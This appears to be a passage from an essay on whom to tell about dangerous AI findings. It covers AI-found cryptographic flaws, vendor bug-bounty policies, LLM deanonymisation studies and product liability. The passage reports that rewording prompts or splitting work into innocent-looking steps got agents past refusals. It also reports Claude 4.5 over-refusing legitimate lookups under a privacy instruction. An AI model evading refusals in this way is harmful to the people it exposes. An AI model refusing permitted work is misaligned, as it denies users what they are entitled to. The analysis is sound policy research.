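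People deciding how much to spend on defence need to know how strong a capability is. Schneier on Security argues that developers should publish overall performance figures and open themselves to independent audits, without necessarily releasing the models. In April, Anthropic had described Mythos Preview's best discoveries but not how often it raised false alarms. The security company Aisle had reproduced many of those discoveries with smaller public models. Organisations outside Glasswing had good reason to want both the false-alarm rate and Aisle's result, because they help in judging whether attackers already had the skill. An attacker could learn from such figures which model to use, but not how to use it. Anthropic has since published part of what was missing, including the share of findings that outside reviewers confirmed.

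Whether to publish a method depends more on the field. CERT/CC's advice to train classifiers on known attacks would be useless if researchers kept the attacks secret. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (April 2026) argues for public threat models, shared vulnerability databases and open tools, because attackers already exchange techniques and organisations that defend themselves in isolation will fall behind. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is more cautious. It says some research on assessing dangerous capabilities is in everyone's interest, but warns that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a model could be sensitive to share. The case for publishing a method is much stronger if it shows defenders how to test their own systems than if it only makes a model more dangerous.

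Releasing code saves work for defenders and attackers alike, as the Brown students found when they borrowed Grover's. The argument for releasing it anyway rests on the history of security tools. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe recalls the alarm over Metasploit, which packages ready-made attacks, over Kali Linux, an operating system full of hacking tools, and over fuzzing, which feeds programs odd inputs until they fail. Saxe writes that each time, the people who said the tools would benefit defenders won the argument and were correct. This history is good evidence about software, where a defender who finds a hole can usually close it. It is weaker for 2026, when thousands of reported flaws are waiting for a patch, and it offers little evidence about biology.

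Publishing the weights goes furthest, because nobody can recall them. Hugging Face became the main advocate of doing so after the July attack, although in 2019 it had decided against releasing its own large GPT-2 model. When safeguards on American models hindered its staff's analysis of the attack, they used a Chinese open-weight model. Fortune (2026) quotes its chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying that a company in the middle of an incident can't have its tools refusing to examine malicious code or its account flagged. He argues that attackers ignore such limits and that open models are the fastest way to give every defender the same capabilities, "not just the biggest companies".

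Hugging Face's business depends on open models, just as Anthropic's and OpenAI's depend on closed ones. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has taken over this debate and hidden its difficulties. Whatever his motive, Delangue is right that a defender who needs permission may not get it in time. OpenAI has since invited Hugging Face into its programme for vetted defenders, but as ORF Middle East remarks, that does nothing for the next target. But Hugging Face got the help it needed from a model that was already public, so the incident better supports letting defenders use skills that attackers already have than being the first to publish a new one.

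## A weakness in mathematics: the cryptography warnings of December 2026

A cipher or signature scheme is a published mathematical method, and thousands of products contain code that implements it. The error that Claude Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL was in how the library implemented a method, so its maintainers could correct it. If the method itself is weak, every product that uses it is weak too, even if its code is correct, and the only fix is to switch to another method.

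Three AI findings about such recipes became public in the second half of 2026. One concerned a scheme that nobody had deployed, one was an attack that requires too much computation for anyone to carry out, and one affected cryptography that protects the internet today.

### HAWK, a scheme with designers and no users

Digital signatures prove that a message or a software update came from its stated sender. NIST, the US institute that sets standards for civilian cryptography, has been looking for signature methods that would withstand attacks by a quantum computer, and HAWK was one of the candidates. Its security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Anyone can see one description of the grid, but signing requires a more convenient one that only the private key's owner has.

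On 28 July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on HAWK. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a symmetry in the lattice, a way of mapping the grid onto itself, that gives an attacker a shortcut. According to the news site CyberScoop, the shortcut cuts HAWK's effective key strength in half. Each bit of strength doubles the attacker's work, so breaking a scheme with 128 bits of strength would take 2<sup>64</sup> steps instead of 2<sup>128</sup>. Doubling the size of the keys would make up for this, but Anthropic said it would also remove much of what made HAWK attractive. The scheme had already survived two years of expert review when the model found the attack, which took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

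Before publishing, Anthropic asked academic experts to check the result and shared it with the US government and industry partners, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The article does not mention HAWK's designers separately, though they may have been among the experts. The attack runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK, so anyone with the code can also check whether it recovers keys and signs messages, as *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out.

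The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (PostQuantum.com, 2026), an article about a later result. They couldn't have fixed the mathematics, but they could withdraw the proposal because it was theirs. No product relied on HAWK, so an embargo would have protected nobody, and publishing the whole attack did the public no harm.

Anthropic also described an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data once two parties share a key. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds. The attack works only on a version with fewer rounds than real products use, so no one had to do anything about it.

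### Two weeks of rumour about lattices

NIST's existing post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA also depend on lattices. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key over a public channel, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. They are the main replacements for today's public-key methods, so a practical attack on them would be very serious.

In November people began to say that an AI model had found one. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes two weeks of rumours, including false claims on social media that someone had broken RSA, a much older method based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi added to the excitement by posting about a "very significant" result, though he noted that it did not concern RSA.

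On 30 November Anthropic released four papers with results found by an internal research version of Claude. Three support the security of lattice-based encryption. The fourth describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

A new panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, had read the results before publication. It called the attack "galactic", a term for a method whose advantage appears only at sizes far beyond any that people use. Even against the lowest security levels of the two standards, the attack would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations. Guessing the 256-bit secret that ML-KEM produces would take at most 2<sup>256</sup> attempts, which is also infeasible but far fewer. The attack would also need a large quantum computer, which nobody has built. The panel found no new way to break widely used lattice-based cryptography with conventional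 computers.

The panel expected researchers to make the attack more efficient, but said it was an open question whether it would ever become practical. It recommended that organisations continue moving to post-quantum methods, choose the highest security level their systems support, and combine schemes based on different mathematics so that one discovery would not defeat all of their protection. NIST also assessed the results and said on 3 December 2026 that it remained confident in its standards.

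Anthropic could publish everything here because the method was useless to attackers and useful to people deciding how far to trust the new standards. Because the panel had been allowed to read the papers first, a sober assessment was available by the day after their release. The earlier rumours did some harm, though. They had just led many people to expect news of broken encryption, and two days later the US government released news of that kind.

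### "Significant", but not "immediate and widespread"

On 2 December 2026 the NSA advised the operators of National Security Systems, the US government's classified and most sensitive military networks, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It wrote that "Frontier SI companies" had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI. The NSA called these discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

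The same day, the NSA took a different tone in a joint statement with CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The three agencies confirmed the disclosures but said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two texts, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026).

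The texts don't strictly contradict each other. The agencies ruled out a threat that is both immediate and widespread, which is consistent with an attack that only a few attackers can carry out now. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, suggests that the attack may be barely practical and so expensive that few organisations could afford it. In that case a foreign intelligence service might threaten a military network years before any criminal could threaten a bank customer, and it would make sense to tell the operators of the two systems different things. But the agencies have not said they meant this, and readers had to infer it from two press releases.

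Others who had been briefed said similarly little. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post in which Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said that his company had been briefed and that the matter was "a big deal". Prince advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, also confirmed the discovery. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it new and valid but saw no immediate threat.

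Many outside experts tried to calm people down. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports them saying that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still adopt the new algorithms quickly. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, called the move a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. By the afternoon of Saturday 5 December, bitcoin, whose signatures depend on elliptic curves, had nevertheless lost more than a quarter of its value since Tuesday.

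According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the government and the companies coordinated their statements that Saturday to settle things. In identical statements, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that researchers at each company, working separately, had discovered that part of the cryptography securing the internet is weaker than people thought. They made the discoveries in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself and were there all along. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers, and are not an immediate threat to the public.

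The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

### What is not public

Neither the agencies nor the companies have named the affected algorithms. They have not said whether an attack needs a quantum computer, how much it would cost to run, or whether anyone has carried one out in full. They also have not disclosed when each company made its discovery, when it told the government, or who else has been briefed. The joint statement leaves open whether OpenAI and Anthropic found the same weakness. If they did, that would be strong evidence that a third developer could find it too.

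NIST's statement helps very little with this. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, observes that NIST seems to be expressing confidence about the published lattice work and does not address the private disclosures. NIST refers only to "quantum-vulnerable" standards, without saying whether RSA or any particular elliptic curve has become weaker. Soghoian adds that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses.

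The best-argued guess comes from Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library and concluded on the day of the NSA's notice that 256-bit elliptic curves "are likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". These include P-256, which NIST has approved and much of the internet uses. The longer advisory accompanying the notice lists several methods for operators to look for in particular. The list includes elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521 but omits RSA. Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a better quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without much better quantum computers, and the agencies mentioned none.

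The NSA might have written the same list without any discovery, because the list consists of methods missing from the agency's two sets of approved algorithms, and P-256 was already missing from both. The advisory's exception for RSA is more suggestive. It allows 2,048-bit keys in some older systems, although the approved sets require longer ones, and Valsorda's extracts contain no similar exception for 256-bit curves used on their own. The security writer Bruce Schneier has since reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256 was broken in the cryptographer's sense, which may mean no more than that an attack takes less work than it should. His report is also unconfirmed.

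### Moving without knowing the flaw

An organisation can protect itself by replacing every older public-key method with a post-quantum one, even if it does not know where the weaknesses lie. The post-quantum standards depend on different mathematics, and the companies say that these standards do not share the weaknesses.

The work begins with an inventory, because many organisations do not know which methods their systems use. The NSA tells operators to list the algorithms behind their keys, signatures and software checks, assess the risk of each, and decide what to replace first. It pays particular attention to cryptography built into hardware, which may be hard or impossible to update after purchase. It also wants new systems to have enough memory and processing power to change algorithms later. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) describes this ability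 to change algorithms as the real measure of readiness, since nobody can promise that the next one will last.

Valsorda would start with the step in which two computers agree on a key. An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once an attack becomes available, and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting it. Software can combine ML-KEM with an older elliptic-curve method, so that an attacker has to break both. The NSA had discouraged such combinations but now accepts them, which Valsorda takes as a sign of its urgency. The change protects new traffic as soon as both ends support it, but not traffic that has already been recorded.

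Signatures take longer to replace. A website can adopt an ML-DSA certificate, but an attacker who can forge the older kind will still succeed against any browser that still accepts the older kind. Websites are fully protected only when devices stop trusting the vulnerable certificates, which can't happen while honest websites depend on them. For organisations that cannot adopt ML-DSA yet, Valsorda suggests RSA with 3,072-bit keys or the P-384 curve as a stopgap. That is sensible if the weakness is confined to 256-bit curves, but if it is as broad as Prince's advice implies, some organisations will spend money moving from one weak method to another.

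On 2 December, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed a transition as soon as possible, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). They include the makers of the Chrome, Safari and Edge browsers. Google and Amazon also run certificate authorities, which issue the certificates that verify websites' identities. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave a date for dropping the old methods in their own systems, which is more useful than an endorsement. They plan to finish in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, with critical systems ready sooner. According to Soghoian, NIST has promised a faster timetable for retiring its older standards.

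Part of the work was already done. About 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare's network uses ML-KEM, usually combined with an older method. That figure covers key agreement, not the share of websites with post-quantum certificates.

Bitcoin owners have to move their own coins, and a few did so within hours of the warning. Four wallets that had been inactive for almost 17 years each moved 50 bitcoins to newer, more secure types of address.

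Haste is also risky. Soghoian fears a repeat of the effort to fix computers before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. A hurried change to an important network can take it down, so an organisation could suffer an outage while trying to avoid an attack that might never reach it.

### What the four views would have advised

Telling the developer first would have been easy, since the developers' own researchers made the discoveries. OpenAI and Anthropic have done much of what this view recommends. They restricted the findings and are adding safeguards to stop commercial and internal models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards may also hinder honest cryptographers, who test schemes by trying to break them, and they do not fix the weak cryptography. The companies themselves point out that American laboratories are not the only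 ones doing this research. A finder who told only the developer would be relying on every other laboratory to miss the same weakness for as long as the old methods remained in use.

People who favor warning those exposed to the harm first would have looked for defenders who could protect many others. Browser makers, cloud companies, certificate authorities and the maintainers of cryptography libraries could have prepared updates under embargo, much as DNA synthesis companies did before Microsoft published its study. Some of this seems to have happened, since Cloudflare received a briefing and eight companies were ready to endorse the government's advice on the day it appeared. But Valsorda, whose library many programs use, was trying to infer what an advisory left unsaid.

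A longer list would have included more of these people and made a leak more likely. Some recipients could also have used the early warning that elliptic curves were at risk to sell their cryptocurrency before the price fell. The recipients could not have worked unnoticed either, because observers would guess the reason if every major browser suddenly began dropping 256-bit curves.

OpenAI and Anthropic followed the third view and went to the government. The NSA could brief its British counterpart, reach the operators of classified networks and issue a warning that people would take seriously. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who works on cryptography, told Newsweek that such a warning from the agency was quite rare. But this gave officials a large say in what everyone else would hear, and their first attempt produced two texts that a news agency could not reconcile. Soghoian thinks NIST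 should speak for the government instead of the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, and that officials should brief independent cryptographers and let them talk. As Soghoian understands it, those who know the details now are sworn to secrecy.

Reporting to the government may also make the next discovery harder. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the NSA is considering sweeping restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research by AI companies (carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026) adds that the rules could require security clearances and give the agency a first look at findings, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such work. Soghoian describes the pause as a shutdown that the NSA imposed. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it would benefit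 from a first look. Clearances would exclude many of the people best able to check a result. In their statement, the two companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They have a commercial interest in fewer restrictions, but if the argument is right, a long pause would mostly delay the researchers who report what they find.

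The fourth view is that the companies should have told everyone at once, either by publishing the attack or by naming only the algorithm. Publishing the attack would have exposed every recorded conversation that relied on the weak method to anyone who could afford to run the attack, and no later migration could undo that. Naming only the algorithm is a closer call. Operators would have known what to replace first, and those with unaffected systems could have kept to a slower and safer schedule. But attackers would also have known which algorithm to target with a capable model. The search that weakened HAWK took 60 hours and $100,000, which is well within the means of any government.

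Withholding the name gained less time than it might have, because Valsorda published a guess on the day of the warning. If the guess is right, attackers have had the clue since 2 December, while cautious operators are still waiting for confirmation. If it is wrong, some of the most conscientious operators are hurrying to replace the wrong thing first.

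## Can a product working as designed contain a flaw?

A developer told about a hazardous ability may reply that the model is meant to work that way. If the developer accepts that the ability is a flaw, it takes responsibility for dealing with it; otherwise, that falls to whoever else has been told. The case for telling the developer first therefore depends on a broad definition of "flaw", unlike the case for first telling potential victims, a government or the public.

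### What AI vendors accept

Most AI vendors have not said whether a product working as designed can contain a flaw. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, from developers of large models to firms that sell data tools. They found no reporting channel at 36% of the vendors, and only 18%, or 48 vendors, mentioned AI risks. Most of those 48 list only a few kinds of problem, so the count for any one kind is small.

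| Kind of finding | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model by querying it | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Vendors mostly agree that a finding is a flaw if it breaks a familiar security rule, for instance when one customer can read another's data. They are much less willing to accept a complaint about what the model writes.

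Public complaints are often about AI products that are working as designed. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation make up 41% of the publicly reported incidents that Piao and colleagues compared with vendors' policies, but only about 5% of vendors accept reports about them. The incidents come from a database that relies heavily on press coverage, so it probably overstates the share of conspicuous failures.

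Vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI findings. Eight wanted a demonstrable impact. Seven, including the travel company Skyscanner, said the behaviour was expected. Skyscanner calls some issues "acceptable behavior from LLM models". Five excluded results that nobody could reproduce consistently, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch the problem.

Google explains in its policy that it has a dedicated channel for reports of abuse risks because "abuse risks are often inherent to product features". Out of context, the quoted remark sounds like a refusal to accept such reports. Eight other vendors, including OpenAI, also direct reports of AI problems to a separate address or form, without offering a reward.

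### How good the reasons are

A behaviour is not acceptable just because the developer expected it. Still, the argument that expected behaviour is not a flaw has some merit. Piao and colleagues compare AI products with spelling checkers, which nobody expects to stop working when the letter is abusive. The writer is responsible for the abuse, and the program has contributed very little. That defence gets weaker as the program contributes more, and a model contributes much more when it explains a step in making a weapon to someone who could not have worked it out.

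Whether a finding meets a vendor's demand for impact depends on where the vendor looks for it. Asana, which makes project management software, excludes bugs with "no measurable security impact", and Google says that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That is true of a jailbreak that produces a rude poem, but if the chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent, the people at risk are outside the session.

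A model's answers vary, so a vendor may have trouble reproducing a result. But attackers can try more than once, and a finder can report how often the result occurs, as Fang and colleagues did when they gave GPT-4 five attempts at each software flaw.

GitHub says it accepts a low risk as "a security/usability trade-off". That is fair enough when the people who benefit from the convenience also bear the risk, but it is harder to defend when the risk falls on others.

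OpenAI objects that problems with a model's behaviour "cannot be fixed directly". This is a sensible reason not to pay for them under a bug bounty, which is meant to reward reports of problems the developer can fix. But the behaviour could still be harmful, and if the developer can't fix it, other people need a warning more.

### Working out who wrote something

Language models can infer who or where a writer is from ordinary text. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) were the first to study this ability at length. They labelled 520 Reddit profiles by hand with facts such as age, income and location, then asked nine models to infer the same facts from the comments. The first guess from OpenAI's GPT-4 matched the labels about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human labelling.

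In one of the team's invented examples, a commuter complains about getting stuck at an intersection while waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, where drivers make these turns. When the team ran the real comments through a commercial tool that removes place names and other personal details, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% but was still 55%.

Before publishing, the researchers contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google and gave them access to all the data. They report that this led to an "active discussion", but mention no change to any model. In their tests, Meta's models refused none of the requests, Anthropic's 2.8% and Google's 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals concerned comments on sensitive topics such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a different safeguard.

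By early 2026, models that could search the web were identifying people by name as well as inferring their age and city. Anthropic had published 1,250 interviews about people's use of AI at work, 125 of them with scientists, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected 24 interviews in which a scientist discussed published work and matched six of them to the publications. Some of those publications were dissertations, which have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

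In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) removed names and links from the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and asked an AI agent to identify the users. It correctly named 226, and about one in ten of its guesses was wrong. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

In a second test, the system searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles. When set so that 99% of its guesses were right, it found 45% of the matches, while an older method that compares structured data found 0.1%. All these people had publicly linked their two accounts, so someone who tries to stay hidden is probably harder to find.

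Some models no longer need to search the web to identify an anonymous author. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Iyyer (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 single reviews from an unpublished set of 15,000, written anonymously for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Without web access or samples of anyone's writing, the model named the right author for 55% of the reviews it was given. It does best with people whose writing was in its training data. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) describes the same limit in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised the journalist Kelsey Piper from unpublished 150-word passages but could not identify people who had published nothing under their own names.

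On 1 December 2026 a team from ETH Zurich, Cedar Research and METR released a study of what an agent can find out about a person whose name it already has. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿's *AI 已经能「开盒」所有人* (2026) reports that the agent compiled files on about 140 volunteers, averaging 12,800 words and costing about $100 each. It used only public web pages and data services that anyone can buy. Of the 89 volunteers who read their whole file, 80% were shocked by at least one thing in it, and 27% thought it could seriously harm them or someone close to them.

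The team also hired three private investigators to answer 88 questions about seven of the volunteers. The investigators scored 55% on average after about four hours' work, at an average cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16, and 78% for $70. The sample was small, and the investigators could only work online, without the interviews and visits they would normally rely on.

### Whom the finders told

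These researchers made different choices about whom to notify. Staab and colleagues contacted the companies that made the models. Li wrote to Anthropic the day after it released the interviews, but mainly in its role as publisher of the data, and asked it to take the interviews down and obtain the participants' consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of the raw transcripts, and that removing details was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". As of 8 January 2026, it had only clarified the description that accompanies the data.

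Lermen and colleagues published their results and a general account of their method, but withheld the code, the agent's exact instructions and the profiles. In their ethics statement, they argue that any moderately skilled person could already get the same results with public models, and that users and platforms could not protect themselves from something they had never heard of. They mention no advance notice to developers, though one of the team, Nicholas Carlini, works at Anthropic. The profiling team also withheld its agent, and it asked developers to test new models for intrusive investigation before release, as they already do for hacking.

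Nobody treated the ability as a bug that a particular person had to fix by a set date. Li came closest, but only because Anthropic could have withdrawn a dataset.

### What a fix would be

A developer would have trouble isolating the ability in order to remove it. A model connects a hook turn with Melbourne by applying information about Australian traffic to the text it is given. It does the same when it helps a tourist who is about to rent a car there.

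Developers can instead train models to refuse. Lermen and colleagues doubt that this would stop a determined user, because their system divides the work into summarising, searching and ranking, and each step looks like an ordinary request. In a blog post on the study, *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen adds that agents sometimes refused, but that small changes to the wording got round this. Refusals also do nothing about open-weight models.

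Comments on the forum post *Claude doesn't know who you are* illustrate how uneven refusals can be. One commenter needed four rounds of persuasion before Claude Opus 4.8 would guess who had written a passage, and the first 20 names it gave were all wrong. Opus 4.7 had named the author without refusing. But Opus 4.8 had previously identified the same commenter from 500 words of another text. These anecdotes do not establish whether Anthropic intended any change.

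Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, which measures the downsides of a safeguard. They gave models pairs of small tables, one of them anonymous, with exactly one person appearing in both. In some tests, they asked only for a business analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. In others, they named a customer and asked the model to find that person's anonymous record. They then repeated the tests with an added instruction to protect privacy.

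| Request | Model | Person identified, before and after | Usefulness score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business analysis | Claude 4.5 | 77%, 7% | 0.97, 0.92 |
| Business analysis | GPT-5 | 13%, 0% | 0.87, 0.77 |
| Find a named customer | Claude 4.5 | 98%, 3% | 0.99, 0.45 |
| Find a named customer | GPT-5 | 85%, 2% | 0.87, 0.82 |

When Claude 4.5 identified someone during a business analysis, the behavior was much like an ordinary bug because the user had not asked for it. Adding one instruction worked much like a patch, nearly eliminating the behavior with little downside.

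Requests to find a particular person are different, because the model is doing what the user wants. The user may have a good reason, such as checking whether an anonymous reviewer ever bought the product. With the instruction in place, Claude 4.5 refused so often that it lost more than half of its usefulness on these tasks. The tables had only ten rows each, so the figures are weak evidence about searches of the open web. Ko and colleagues also did not test the instruction against a user who splits the job into innocent-looking requests.

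Other changes are outside the developer's control. Lermen suggests that platforms limit how fast anyone can download posts, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. Individuals can reveal less about themselves, though planting false clues may not be worth the effort. One volunteer in the profiling study tried it, even thanking an invented girlfriend in a research paper. The agent noted in its file that the target was deliberately obscuring things, and that false clue added only 5% to its costs.

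### A broken rule or a harmed person

The standard definition of a vulnerability supports the view that a flaw can exist only in relation to a policy. On this view, a developer's published rules can turn an intended ability into a flaw. For example, if a developer had published a rule that its model will not identify who wrote an anonymous text, Iyyer's result would be a bug report, because the model would have violated that rule 55% of the time. Without such a rule, the same result is only a capability finding.

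This approach gives the finder something definite to prove and the developer a way to sort reports. It also rewards companies for promising as little as possible. Implicit policies are supposed to prevent that, but they leave room for argument, as Li's exchange with Anthropic shows. The AI interviewer had told participants from the general workforce that nothing they said would be "personally attributed" to them, which a participant could easily have taken as a promise of anonymity. Anthropic relied on the consent to publish and denied that any safeguard had failed by calling the removal of details a courtesy.

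The alternative is to treat harm as sufficient. The OECD's *AI Large Language Models Enable Mass Online Deanonymization, Threatening User Privacy* (2026), an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, classes the work of Lermen and colleagues as an incident or hazard, although nothing had malfunctioned. The entry's summary is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official views, but the entry is a fair example of classifying events by their effects.

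This view is attractive mainly because it favors the victim. Someone whose address a model has worked out may never have used that model or agreed to its rules, so it would be odd if their complaint depended on the wording of the developer's policy. One volunteer in the profiling study was sure his home address appeared nowhere online, but the agent found it. Another read about an affair he thought he had hidden well.

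The agent also made mistakes, and 97% of the volunteers found at least one. In one file, it mistook a family cat with a Facebook account for the volunteer's sister. In another, it wrongly accused a participant of exaggerating his achievements, an accusation he said could ruin a career. A vendor that excludes reports of expected behaviour and hallucinations could reject a report about the correct address as expected behaviour and one about the false accusation as a hallucination.

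It is hard to limit what counts as a flaw, as it is with the hazards that FLARE-AI accepts. The ability that exposes an anonymous reviewer also helps a shop catch fake reviews. A workable test has to depend on more than harm, for instance on whether the developer could have made the product safer at a reasonable price.

### Defective by design

Courts have considered this question for decades, and a product that works as designed can still be defective. A bottle that leaves the factory cracked has a manufacturing defect, because it differs from what its maker intended. A lawnmower sold without a blade guard may have a design defect, even if every mower matches the drawings perfectly. The maker can't answer a complaint about the design by showing that the mower works as designed. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary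 of US law, counts a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative leaves the product not reasonably safe.

Ko and colleagues' privacy instruction can serve as the alternative design. With it, GPT-5 identified almost nobody and remained nearly as useful when asked to find a named customer, so leaving the instruction out looks hard to justify. The maker of Claude 4.5 could fairly reply that the same instruction ruins its product for honest users making that request. A knife maker could similarly argue that a knife unable to cut anyone would be useless in a kitchen.

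The European Union is about to apply its own test to software. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (European Union, 2024), which replaces rules from 1985, makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, regardless of fault. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Union, 2026) moved its start a day earlier, to cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December to write it into national law.

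The law firm Covington (2025) says that the directive covers AI and other software and allows claims for psychological harm. Reed Smith, another law firm, adds that failing to supply security updates can itself be a defect, and that companies cannot use a contract to escape liability. The victim does not have to be a customer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires, and courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it. A model that does exactly what its developer wanted could therefore be defective.

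Even so, the directive would do little for most of the people in these studies. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damaged property and lost personal data. Its preamble says that an infringement of privacy does not create liability by itself. If a stalker used a model to find someone and attacked them, the victim might have a claim against the developer, though a court would have to decide how much of the harm to attribute to the model. If an angry colleague learned a reviewer's name, the reviewer would probably have to rely on another law, such as data protection law. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and this exemption may cover some open-weight models.

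Liability law also applies only after someone has been harmed, whereas a finder hopes to prevent the harm. But the people running a disclosure scheme could ask about alternative designs before anyone is harmed. If a finder can point to a workable change, the report belongs with the developer, whatever the product was meant to do. That would cover the unrequested identifications that Ko and colleagues recorded, but not the search that Lermen and colleagues assembled from ordinary tasks, at least until somebody proposes a safeguard that can detect it.

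## Can anyone who is told do anything about it?

If no change to the model would work, the finder has to look for somebody else who can act, and there may be nobody. Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to check by asking whether publishing a piece of research helps attackers more than defenders. A private warning doesn't help attackers unless it leaks, but defenders need much the same things to act on it as to act on a published paper.

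### When a warning is useful

A warning changes little if people would have learned the information anyway. Attackers may make the discovery themselves or get it from one another, and then secrecy protects nobody. Defenders may also know already. Each report is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses, but an alarm about a technology's one obvious misuse is redundant. Shevlane and Dafoe reject a related excuse for publishing, that another team will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what they would want the whole field to decide, since otherwise every team could use the others to justify publishing.

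People also have to be able to use what they learn. A working exploit may contain everything an attacker needs, but an attacker who reads a paper about a virus still needs a laboratory. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to help most in a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it. A finder who fears a leak should therefore worry less about the best intelligence agencies than about people a level or two below them. Learning about an attack doesn't always help defenders either. For example, a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps someone make a bomb, but an engineer can't use it to design a shelter.

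There also has to be a solution. People are more likely to find one if more of them look for it, and if the weakness is superficial rather than part of how the system works. Detecting the attack is sometimes enough. In other cases nothing works, just as nobody has managed to make a vaccine for some viruses.

Finally, the remedy has to reach the people at risk. The owner of a website can change its code once for everybody, but other remedies require thousands of people to replace equipment or give up a habit, and many of them won't. Defenders need all of these conditions, so a warning can fail if even one is missing.

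Shevlane and Dafoe give an example from locksmithing of a published flaw that was hard to fix. Many offices, hotels and apartment buildings have a master key that opens every door and individual keys that each open one. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out the master key from a single ordinary key. Blaze wrote that there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" except to replace the system with one that had no master key. Building owners would have lost a useful convenience, and somebody would have had to change the locks by hand all over the world. Publishing a flaw usually leads to a patch in Blaze's field but not in locksmithing, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility.

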